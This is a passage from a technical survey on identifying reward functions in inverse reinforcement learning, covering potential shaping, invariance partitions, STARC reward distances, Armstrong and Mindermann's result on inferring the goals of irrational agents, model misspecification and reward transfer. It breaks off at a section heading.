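| Move | Original reward | Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 5 | Φ(A) = 0.9, Φ(B) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| B to C | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Wait in B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
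| B to A | 0 | −5 | −0.19 |

The return for walking straight from A to C is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, the same as under the original reward, even though the rewards of 4.5 and −4 seem to make B attractive and C unattractive. An agent in B also still does best by entering C at once, which gives −4. Waiting one step first gives −4.1, and waiting forever gives −5. Under the original reward, the same three plans give 1, 0.9 and 0, each 5 higher than under the new one.

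In the last column, the potential of each state is the best return the agent can get from it. This removes the reward for reaching C and leaves only penalties for leaving the best route. "Reach C" and "avoid these mistakes" describe a goal differently but produce the same behaviour here.

Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards that do not come from a potential. In the corridor, suppose a designer adds a reward of 4.5 for entering B but no penalty for leaving it. An agent that walks back and forth between A and B forever gets a return of about 23.7, while one that goes on to C gets 4.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.4. With the potential Φ(B) = 5, returning to A carries a penalty of 5, so a round trip from A adds 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.

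A constant bonus or penalty at every step can change behaviour if the task can end. In a task without terminal states and with a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of 10 everywhere lowers every reward by 1 and does not affect behaviour. In a task that can end, subtracting 1 from the reward at every step is not potential shaping, because the terminal state must have potential 0. The penalty can then give the agent a reason to finish early.

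*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without more knowledge of the environment, potential shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to keep the agent's best policy optimal under the original reward. Someone who knows the environment can safely change the reward in other ways too.

A later result helps to explain why shaped rewards look misleading. Many learning algorithms start with an estimate of the return each action will bring and update it as they learn. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as a learner with the original rewards whose initial estimates come from the potential. The 4.5 for entering B therefore works like an optimistic initial estimate of the return from entering B, and it is a mistake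 to read it as part of the agent's goal.

### Comparing sources of data

Skalse and colleagues order sources of data by their invariance partitions. The invariance partition of a source *f* groups together the rewards *R* that give the same data *f*(*R*), such as the same policy or the same probability for each answer to a question. The source *f* is *no more ambiguous* than a source *g* if any two rewards with *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) also have *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂), so each group in *f*'s partition lies within a single group in *g*'s. A use *h* of the learned reward tolerates the ambiguity of *f* exactly when *f* is no more ambiguous than *h*.

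Anything computed from *f* is at least as ambiguous about the reward as *f* is. An important example of *f* is the *Q-function*, where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. If two rewards have the same Q-function, no amount of watching an agent that chooses its actions from those values can distinguish them.

To describe the classes, Skalse and colleagues list the changes that turn a reward into another member of its class. Besides potential shaping, they use the following:

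- *Successor redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the expected reward. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and earns 1 both times, the rewards 3 and −1 have the same average. Rewards for impossible transitions can change freely.
- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- A *mask* lets the rewards of a chosen set of transitions vary freely, for example those that the agent can never reach.
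- An *optimality-preserving transformation* keeps only the set of optimal actions. It gives each state a new value Ψ(*s*). The new reward plus γΨ(*s*′) must have an expected value of exactly Ψ(*s*) for every action that was optimal before, and less than Ψ(*s*) for every other action.

In the last definition, Ψ(*s*) equals the best return available from *s* under the new reward. If an agent makes a single choice among three actions with rewards 3, 2 and 1, changing the rewards to 3, 1 and 2 preserves optimality, although it reverses the order of the two inferior actions. Potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling are special cases of optimality-preserving transformations.

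Successor redistribution is possible only if the reward can depend on the state that follows an action. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, each state-action pair has a single reward and there is nothing to redistribute. Redistribution also depends on the transition probabilities, so two reward functions that it makes equivalent in one environment may not be equivalent in another where those probabilities differ.

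### What each source determines

Most methods for learning from demonstrations assume one of three kinds of expert. An optimal expert takes only the best actions. A *Boltzmann-rational* expert makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. It takes action *a* in state *s* with probability proportional to exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)), so a larger β means fewer mistakes. A *maximum causal entropy* expert maximises the return plus a bonus for acting randomly, which leads to the same formula with a modified Q-function.

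Other methods learn from evaluations of behaviour. A *complete trajectory* begins in one of the starting states and continues without end, while a *fragment* is any finite stretch of possible transitions, including an empty one. The catalogue by Skalse and colleagues includes these results for unlimited data:

| Source | Determines the reward up to |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | optimality-preserving transformations |
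| Boltzmann-rational policy | potential shaping and successor redistribution |
| Maximum causal entropy policy | potential shaping and successor redistribution |
| Exact returns of fragments | a mask of impossible transitions |
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | shaping with potential 0 at all starting states, and a mask of unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | a mask of impossible transitions |
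| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and a mask of unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | at least positive scaling and a mask of impossible transitions, and more in some environments |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | at least equal-potential shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable transitions; the exact extent is unknown |

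Shaping doesn't change how a Boltzmann-rational expert behaves, because it lowers *Q*(*s*, *a*) by Φ(*s*) for every action in *s*, and the expert's choice probabilities depend only on the differences between these values. With β = 1 and two actions worth 2 and 1, the expert takes the better one 73% of the time. If shaping changes the values to −3 and −4, it still does so 73% of the time. Doubling the original values to 4 and 2 raises this to 88%, so an observer who knows β can infer the scale of the reward from how often the expert makes mistakes.

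Optimal behaviour contains no such information about scale. The result in the first row also requires the expert to take every optimal action at least sometimes, so that the learner can conclude that the actions the expert never takes are worse. Without this condition, the zero reward again fits every policy. The theorem also assumes that the expert's policy depends only on which actions are optimal. Otherwise, an expert with two equally good actions could, in principle, encode the entire reward function in the digits of the probability of choosing one of them.

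Watching an optimal expert act gives even less information about the reward than knowing its policy, since the expert may never enter some states. The reward in those states can vary freely as long as entering them does not become worthwhile.

Some sources of information about a reward function can't be ranked by how informative they are. Successor redistribution leaves the Q-function unchanged but can change the returns of complete trajectories, whereas some shaping leaves those returns unchanged but changes the Q-function. Combining such sources can therefore rule out more reward functions than either source does alone.

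Most of this ambiguity is harmless for someone who only wants an optimal policy in the same environment. Every source in the table is enough for that except noiseless comparisons, which can fail when outcomes depend on chance.

### Why mistakes can be informative

It may seem odd that a person who makes mistakes can provide more information than one who never does. In the standard model of noisy comparisons, a person who sees two fragments with returns *G*₁ and *G*₂ prefers the second with probability

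exp(β*G*₂) / (exp(β*G*₁) + exp(β*G*₂)).

A mistake is more likely when the returns are close together, so the frequency of mistakes measures the distance between them. If the first fragment is empty, with a return of 0, and the second is a single transition that the person prefers with probability *p*, the formula gives the transition's reward as ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / β. With β = 1, a probability of 73% means a reward of 1, and 88% means a reward of 2. A person who never errs would prefer the transition every time in both cases.

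This difference can affect which policy is best. Suppose a robot makes one choice, after which the task ends. A safe route earns 2. A risky route earns 5 or 1 with equal probability, so it is better on average, earning 3. If the higher reward were 2.5 instead of 5, the average would be 1.75 and the safe route would be better. The three outcomes have the same order in both cases, and all are better than nothing, so a person who makes no errors gives the same answer to every comparison. A noisy person with β = 1 prefers the best outcome to the safe one 95% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second.

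Noiseless comparisons are sometimes much more informative. In one example by Skalse and colleagues, the agent stays in a single state and has two actions, which earn 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the second action once is worth as much as taking the first one twice. Any change to the rewards that breaks this tie changes the result of a comparison, so the comparisons determine the reward up to scale. In another example, the only rewarded transition leads to a state where nothing more happens, and every positive reward for that transition gives the same comparison results.

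A person who makes no errors can also provide the missing information by comparing gambles. In the robot's case, one could ask whether the person prefers the safe outcome or a coin toss between the other two. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that choices between gambles determine a utility function up to its scale and zero point. Such choices determine a reward function up to positive scaling, shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and changes to the reward on unreachable transitions.

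The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on having a lot of data. To estimate a probability, a researcher has to show each pair many times or rely on a model that connects different pairs. With β = 1, fragments with rewards of 6.9 and 9.2 are preferred to an empty fragment 99.9% and 99.99% of the time, respectively. These rates differ only in how often rare mistakes occur, so the researcher would need thousands of answers to tell them apart.

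It also depends on the assumed form of the noise. Suppose a person presses the wrong button 10% of the time, however large the difference in reward is. Someone who applies the standard model with β = 1 infers a difference of about 2.2 for every pair, although the answers contain only information about order. This mistake is detectable because the inferred differences do not add up. If *x* is 2.2 better than *y*, and *y* is 2.2 better than *z*, then *x* should be 4.4 better than *z*, but the inferred difference is again 2.2. A wrong value of β cannot be detected this way, because it only rescales all the rewards.

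In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) points out that a wrong assumption about the link between rewards and preferences can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the resulting policy. The paper develops methods that learn a policy directly without assuming a particular link.

### Rewards that rank all policies alike

The 2023 catalogue did not establish which changes preserve the ranking of all policies. This matters because learning algorithms often fail to find an optimal policy, and two rewards with the same best policy may have different second-best policies. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ by potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling. A Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy therefore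 determines the ranking in its own environment, provided the expert behaves as the model assumes, but an optimal policy generally does not.

Each of these changes multiplies the reward by a positive number and adds a function from a fixed collection. The changes can be combined and undone, so they also form a group. The rewards that rank all policies in the same order make up one orbit of this group. These orbits are infinite, unlike the orbits of relabelled digits.

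The classes of reward functions that produce the same behaviour can be large. With ten states, four actions and rewards that depend on the next state, a reward function consists of 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers. A Boltzmann-rational policy has three independent probabilities per state, or 30 in total. Even if the observer knows β, the policy leaves 370 degrees of freedom in the reward function undetermined, though none of them affects the ranking of policies in that environment.

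Comparing two reward functions number by number is therefore misleading. A reward multiplied by a tiny positive number and the same reward multiplied by the corresponding negative number are almost equal numerically, but they rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate propose a family of distances called STARC, for "standardised reward comparison", which they compute as follows:

1. Choose a policy and find its return *V*(*s*) from each state. Replace the reward for each action by the expected value of *R* − *V*(*s*) + γ*V*(*s*′). This removes the effects of shaping and successor redistribution.
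2. Divide the result by its overall size, unless it is zero, to remove the effect of scaling.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

For the policy that always moves towards C in the corridor, step 1 turns both the original reward and the one with Φ(B) = 5 into the list of penalties in the table's last column. The STARC distance between the two rewards is therefore 0, although their original values differ by as much as 5. The STARC paper proves that a small distance guarantees that an agent loses little by optimising one reward instead of the other, and that a large distance means it could lose a lot.

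### Symmetries of the environment

The catalogue contains only changes to the numbers in a reward function. An environment can also have its own symmetries, which swap states with other states and actions with other actions. Their effect on identifying a goal is inferred here from the definitions.

A symmetry σ of the environment is a permutation of the states, together with a matching permutation of the actions, that preserves all transition probabilities:

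P(σ*s*′ | σ*s*, σ*a*) = P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*).

Suppose two corridors like the one above lead from A, one to the left and one to the right. Swapping left and right everywhere is a symmetry, σ. It turns a reward *R* for reaching the left end into a reward σ*R* for reaching the right end, and the best policy for *R*, which goes left, into the best policy for σ*R*, which goes right. Unlike potential shaping, this symmetry changes the behaviour as well as the reward, so a single demonstration is enough to distinguish the two goals.

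The exchange leaves the goal undecided only if the observations share the symmetry, so that *f*(σ*R*) = *f*(*R*). This holds for an observer who records only the agent's own score or the number of steps it takes. The best return from A is 0.9 for either goal, and both agents arrive after two steps. If the agent can start at different places, the probabilities of those starting places must also be symmetric.

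A symmetric reward causes a different problem. If both ends earn 1, going left and going right are equally good, but an expert may always go left out of habit. A learner that assumes the unused action is worse will wrongly infer that the reward favours the left end. The demonstrations are optimal, but the learner's inference is valid only if the expert uses every optimal action.

Shaping can also hide a symmetry of the goal. If a designer applies the potential of 5 only to the middle of the left corridor, the rewards along the left route are 4.5 and −4, while those along the right route are 0 and 1. Each route is still worth 0.9 from A, so the behaviour remains symmetric even though the rewards do not. Rewriting a constraint can hide a symmetry of the solutions in the same way. Anyone looking for symmetries of the behaviour should therefore standardise the reward first.

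### Feasible reward sets

Much recent theory studies the *feasible reward set*, which contains all rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal, instead of trying to select a single reward. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) traces the idea to Ng and Russell, who used it implicitly, and dates its explicit definition to 2021. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines the set as the rewards for which, in every state, taking any action and then following the expert's policy gives no higher expected return than following the expert's policy from the start.

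Each reward belongs to exactly one class in an invariance partition, but the feasible sets of different experts overlap because they all contain the zero reward.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, proved that feasible sets cannot be learned efficiently in large or continuous environments without further assumptions, even if rewards and transitions are linear combinations of known features. Known algorithms work for small environments, where the number of samples they need grows at most with the square of the number of states.

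The paper therefore replaces the yes-or-no test of whether a reward is feasible with a graded measure, *compatibility*, which depends on how far the expert falls short of the best possible return under that reward. Suppose an expert in the corridor waits once in B and then enters C. If the goal is to reach C, the expert's return from A is 0.81 instead of 0.9, a shortfall of 0.09. If the goal is to stay in B, with a reward of 1 for each step of waiting, the return is 0.9 instead of 9, a shortfall of 8.1. Reaching C is clearly the more plausible goal. But the zero reward has a shortfall of 0 and is more compatible than either, so grading makes learning easier without removing the ambiguity.

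*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) also studies imperfect experts. Its method takes a known limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum, and keeps only the reward functions that respect every limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the remaining set, and is certain to shrink it if the demonstrator visits new situations and has a low enough limit. For example, suppose the earlier demonstrations cover 50 state-action pairs, and a new demonstrator spends 20% of the discounted time on other pairs. If rewards are scaled to add up to 1 over all pairs, a limit below 0.2 / 50 = 0.004 guarantees that the set shrinks.

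With suitable demonstrators, the method can exclude every reward under which the true optimal policy would be suboptimal, even if none of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. But it cannot exclude a constant reward, because every policy is optimal under one. Kim and colleagues therefore need additional rules for choosing a useful reward from those that remain.

For experts whose choices follow the maximum-entropy model, newer work has mostly extended the earlier result. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits that result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to the machine-learning researchers Cao and colleagues (2021). Economists had met the same problem when inferring people's preferences from sequences of decisions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general, possibly infinite, spaces of states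 and actions. In these spaces, behaviour over a fixed number of steps determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes to the reward on transitions that have probability zero.

Researchers often handle the remaining ambiguity by adding a *normalization*, a condition that only one reward in each class satisfies. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes the selected reward as a unique representative that is observationally equivalent to the true reward. Like the dictionary order in constraint programming, a normalization leaves one candidate without showing that it is the intended one.

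### Reward functions for language models

Developers often train language models with a reward function learned from people's comparisons of answers. *Learning from Failures* (2025) models this as a decision process with a single step, in which the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. Since the process then ends, potential shaping only subtracts a number that depends on the prompt:

*R*′(prompt, answer) = *R*(prompt, answer) − Φ(prompt).

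People normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so a number added to both scores cancels, and this number can differ between prompts. Scores of 3 and 1 give the same preferences as scores of −7 and −9. The catalogue's noisy comparisons of complete trajectories leave less freedom, because they also include comparisons between different starting states, which force those states to have equal potentials.

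The freedom does no harm if a developer uses the reward only to choose among answers to the same prompt. It matters if the developer compares scores across prompts, for example by sending every answer that scores below 0 to a human reviewer. The developer cannot tell from preference data whether such a threshold is equally strict for all prompts.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that preference data generally do not have a unique best-fitting reward, but that the reward becomes unique if one knows the reward of a reference action. A measured value for that reward supplies information about the intended reward, but setting it to 0 for every prompt is only a normalization. This hides that the reference answer may be good for one prompt and bad for another.

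More flexible models of human judgement can add ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer an average reward and a spread, which represents variation in how people value it. Multiplying all averages and spreads by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged, so preferences no longer determine the scale of the reward. Adding the same constant to every average also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

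The paper resolves both ambiguities with two *anchors*, the probabilities that an answer's value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. The thresholds set the zero point and the unit of measurement, which comparisons between answers leave undetermined. Suppose an answer's value has a 97.7% chance of exceeding a threshold of 0 and an 84.1% chance of exceeding a threshold of 1. If the value is normally distributed, its average *r* is two spreads above 0 and one spread above 1. So *r* = 2*s* and *r* = 1 + *s*, where *s* is the spread, which gives *s* = 1 and *r* = 2.

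## Inferring a goal when the agent's rationality is unknown

The results on demonstrations in the previous section assume that the observer knows how an expert turns rewards into actions. Nobody knows this about humans. People procrastinate, misjudge risks and forget things, so an observer who wants to learn a person's goal from behaviour also has to work out how well the person pursues it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an agent's behaviour alone cannot determine both its goal and its rationality, and argues that preferring simple explanations does not help.

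### One act, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy π = *p*(*R*). A pair (*p*, *R*) is *compatible* with π if it produces that policy. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so that a shortage of data is not an issue.

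Suppose someone who can have tea or coffee takes tea. At least three pairs are compatible with this choice:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | tea |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | either |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | coffee |

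We cannot tell what the person prefers by watching them keep choosing tea or by changing the menu. If the tea runs out, a rational person who ranks tea above coffee above water takes coffee, and so does an anti-rational person with the opposite ranking.

The same reversal works for any planner. Define −*p* as the planner that does with each reward what *p* would do with its negative, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

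(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*).

Replacing (*p*, *R*) with (−*p*, −*R*) therefore never changes the policy. Doing this twice restores the original pair, so the reversal is a symmetry whose orbits have at most two members. It maps the rational tea drinker to the anti-rational one. The indifferent planner with zero reward forms an orbit by itself, because the reversal changes neither the planner nor the reward.

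Behaviour does not rule out any other reward function either. For any policy π and any reward *R*, a planner *p* that ignores the reward and always returns π satisfies *p*(*R*) = π.

A cautious helper can reduce the greatest possible loss but not eliminate it. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, bringing tea can leave the person up to 2 worse off, when tea is worth −1 and coffee 1. Tossing a coin lowers the greatest possible loss to 1, and no other strategy does better. The general bound, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work on corrupted reward signals, is that for any policy, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. In the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2018), one reviewer therefore saw little new in this part and considered the result about simplicity the main contribution.

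### Why simplicity may not select the right pair

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written *K*, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They show that three *degenerate* pairs are about as simple as any pair compatible with π:

- the indifferent planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
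- a greedy planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for every other action;
- the reversal of the greedy pair, with both parts negated.

The proof is short:

1. Take the simplest pair (*p*, *R*) that is compatible with π.
2. Applying *p* to *R* produces π, which adds only a short instruction to the program.
3. A few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs.
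4. The complexity of each degenerate pair is therefore at most *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*, where *c* is the length of the added instructions.

Choosing a degenerate pair could do harm. A helper that adopts the zero reward has no reason to do anything. One that adopts the greedy pair's reward tries to reproduce everything the person does, including mistakes. For example, if the person often misses trains, it would help them miss trains.

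The reversed pair (−*p*, −*R*) is also within *c* of (*p*, *R*) in complexity, since it adds little more than two minus signs. So even if the reasonable pair were among the simplest, the reversed pair would be too.

Counting running time as well as length does not solve the problem, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in the rest.

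### Where the argument depends on its assumptions

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on the size of *c*. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each additional bit of length, so a pair that is ten bits shorter is 1,024 times as probable. If the reasonable pair were the simplest and the degenerate ones needed 100 more bits, the theorem would still hold, but a learner using this prior would almost certainly select the reasonable pair. A reviewer of an earlier draft asked for an upper bound on *c*.

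The constant also depends on the programming language. A language with a command for "take the highest" gives the rational tea drinker a shorter description than the anti-rational one, and a language with only "take the lowest" may do the opposite. Relying on that difference of a few bits therefore means assuming the answer when choosing the language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that some language could encode the right pair as "0". They restrict the theorem to "reasonable" languages, which express the basic operations briefly, but "reasonable" has no accepted definition.

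The theorem also leaves open whether the reasonable pair is the simplest. If brains work by something like applying a planner to a reward, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain both parts, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is not the simplest, and give several reasons.

One reason is that human biases take a lot of information to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But a complicated pair can still be the simplest account of complicated behaviour. Another reason is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate preferences from errors without finding one. Their failure is weak evidence, since the shortest program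 for something can be extremely hard to find.

Judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person, depending on how the question is asked. If two cultures divide the same behaviour into different pairs of planner and reward, the behaviour cannot determine both pairs, so at least one division needs further information. This supports the view that people use more than behaviour and simplicity when they judge each other's goals, but it does not show which pair is shortest. The reviewer who had called the complexity assumption strong and unjustified found the explanation in the reply convincing. The assumption is still a conjecture, whereas the reversal holds for every planner and reward.

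### Assumptions that can separate the explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that observation cannot supply. For example, an observer might assume that people make a particular kind of mistake. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. An observer who assumes that the student overvalues short-term rewards may instead infer that the student loves writing through the night.

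If the assumption is right, a bias can even make the agent's goal easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, while an over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This assumption is not enough by itself, because an anti-rational planner can be just as consistent. They therefore also assume either that the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. An observer who knows that someone prefers tea can reject the anti-rational explanation when that person chooses tea.

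Their experiments used twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator, including short-sighted and overconfident ones, in random mazes with seven rewarded squares. The learner inferred the rewards, and the researchers then measured how much true reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred ones:

| Method | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
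| Assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

The last result is expected from the reversal, since nothing in that method favours a reward over its negative. One drawback of learning the planner is that a neural network only approximates planning. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning model reached 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards.

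The known rewards must come from a source other than the behaviour, and the planner must carry over to new tasks. Someone who is rational about drinks and anti-rational about everything else would pass every test that involves drinks. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

An observer could also look for evidence inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and believe that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe that he has the better hand. In this situation, the two goals are exact opposites. Her decision procedure could reveal which one she has. If she wants the money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50%. If she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates the chance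 from his confident manner and calls if it is below 50%. But this works only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, so the observer has to assume an interpretation of Alice's internal symbols. Relabelled concepts pose the same problem for neural networks.

Asking Alice what she wants still requires assumptions, because her answer is also an action that her planner produces. The observer has to assume that she is trying to tell the truth and is able to.

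### How a slightly wrong model misleads

Most methods fix a model of the demonstrator in advance. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when that model is wrong. The learner assumes that behaviour comes from a model *f*, but it comes from *g*. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward *R*′ such that *f*(*R*′) = *g*(*R*), where *R* is the true reward. The inference succeeds if *R*′ and *R* have the same optimal policies or, by a stricter standard, rank all policies in the same order.

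The Boltzmann model gives the right optimal policies for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. It gives the right ranking of all policies only if the demonstrator is exactly Boltzmann-rational, though the learner may have the wrong value of β. The optimality model tolerates no error. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate or wrong transition probabilities.

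An error in β is harmless only if β has the correct sign. In a single choice, changing the signs of both β and the reward leaves all probabilities unchanged. This is the tea drinker's reversal, and the Boltzmann model excludes it by assuming that β is positive.

Skalse and Abate (2024) found, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they expected in 2022. On the STARC scale they used, two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders are at a distance of 1, and unrelated rewards are at about 0.5. However small the error in the discount rate, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be at a distance below 0.5 from the true one.

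The reason is that potential shaping cancels only at the right discount rate. Suppose an agent can go from A to C directly or through B, and a learner assumes a discount rate of 0.9 when the true rate is 0.89. A potential of 1,000 at B adds 900 to the reward for entering B and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for going on to C. At the assumed rate, the two changes cancel, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the learner cannot tell the shaped reward from the original. At the true rate, the route through B gains 900 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 10, which can easily change which route is best. A larger potential has the same effect when the error in the rate is smaller.

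Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar problem through successor redistribution. Suppose an action leads to one of two states, with rewards of 500 and −500. The expected reward is 0 if both states are equally likely, but 10 if the true probabilities are 51% and 49%.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred goal. With β = 1, a person takes tea 50.5% of the time if it is worth 0.02 more than coffee, and 49.5% if it is worth 0.02 less. An error of one percentage point therefore reverses the inferred ranking, which is a STARC distance of 1. This distance exaggerates the harm, because the wrong drink is worth only 0.02 less to the person. Excluding very small rewards does not prevent the reversal, since tea could be worth 10.02 and coffee 10.

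These are worst-case results, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also constructed small biases that cause large errors, but considered them unlikely in practice. They proved that the expected squared error in the reward's parameters grows at most in proportion to the error in the behavioural model if behaviour is *log-concave*. Log-concavity roughly means that once an action becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises, it cannot become more likely again.

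In a test of this, ten people steered a simulated lunar lander and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell as the assumed model of the pilot moved from near-optimal towards how these people actually flew.

Skalse and Abate object that the bound assumes a unique best-fitting reward, and that the numerical distance between rewards is a poor guide to behaviour. Their results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues, because the latter's experiments left only one number unknown, such as the position of the pad. Such a narrow set of candidates leaves little room for shaping or reversed signs, but the designer must already know the form of the goal.

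An observer can also make serious errors simply by being wrong about which options a person had. If someone takes tea because the coffee machine is broken, an observer who does not know this may think they prefer tea. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines such mistakes. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's best available response for the worst possible one, so its estimate moves towards the opposite of the true reward.

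*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives guarantees for some imperfect demonstrators. It assumes that a reward close to the true one would explain the expert's behaviour in every environment considered. The learned reward then performs about as well as the expert, apart from the usual error due to limited data. The guarantees cover people who are slightly wrong about the objective or noisier than the learner assumes, but not people with biases that no nearby reward can explain.

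With limited data, a wrong value for the rationality parameter β matters more than the theory for unlimited data suggests, because β determines how strongly each choice counts as evidence. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which slightly underestimating the expert's rationality appeared safer than overestimating it, and a deliberate underestimate worked best when there were few demonstrations.

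A single β may also be too crude, since a person teaching a robot can attend to some features of a task and overlook others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own rationality parameter and asks for more demonstrations focused on the neglected features. The method assumes that the person's reward stays the same between the two rounds, and that people pay attention to a feature when the robot asks them to.

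## When equivalent goals come apart in a new environment

People often learn a reward in one environment in order to use it in another. For example, a company might learn how people drive in one city and train cars for a second city with the result. Whether an undecided goal causes trouble depends on that use. As Skalse and colleagues define ambiguity tolerance, a use *g* of the reward tolerates the ambiguity of a data source *f* if, for all rewards *R* and *R*′,

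*f*(*R*′) = *f*(*R*) implies *g*(*R*′) = *g*(*R*).

Both functions usually depend on the environment. Suppose *f* gives the best policies in the training environment and *g* gives the best policies in the deployment environment. The condition is trivially true when the two environments are the same, because *f* and *g* are then the same function. If the environments differ, a single pair of rewards can be enough to violate it.

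### One action with two outcomes

Suppose a delivery robot makes one choice, after which its task ends. Action *a* is a shortcut that ends on a path (*s*₁) or in a flower bed (*s*₂) with equal probability. Action *b* is to stay where it is, which pays 0. One owner does not mind the flower bed, and another minds it very much:

| | Reward on the path | Reward in the flower bed | Value of *a* in training | Value of *a* if it always ends in the flower bed |
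|---|---|---|---|---|
| First owner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second owner | 11 | −9 | 1 | −9 |

In training, both owners value *a* at 1 and prefer it to *b*. Demonstrations cannot distinguish the owners even if the demonstrators make mistakes, since a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 takes the shortcut 73% of the time for either owner. The owners' rewards differ only by successor redistribution.

At a new site, the shortcut always ends in the flower bed. The first owner still wants the robot to take the shortcut, but the second wants the robot to stay where it is. A robot that works for the second owner but has learned the first owner's reward loses 9 on every delivery.

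A much smaller change can have the same effect. If the shortcut ends on the path with probability *p*, the second owner values it at 11*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 9. This is negative when *p* is below 0.45, so a fall from 50% to 44% makes the owners disagree.

### The transfer theorem

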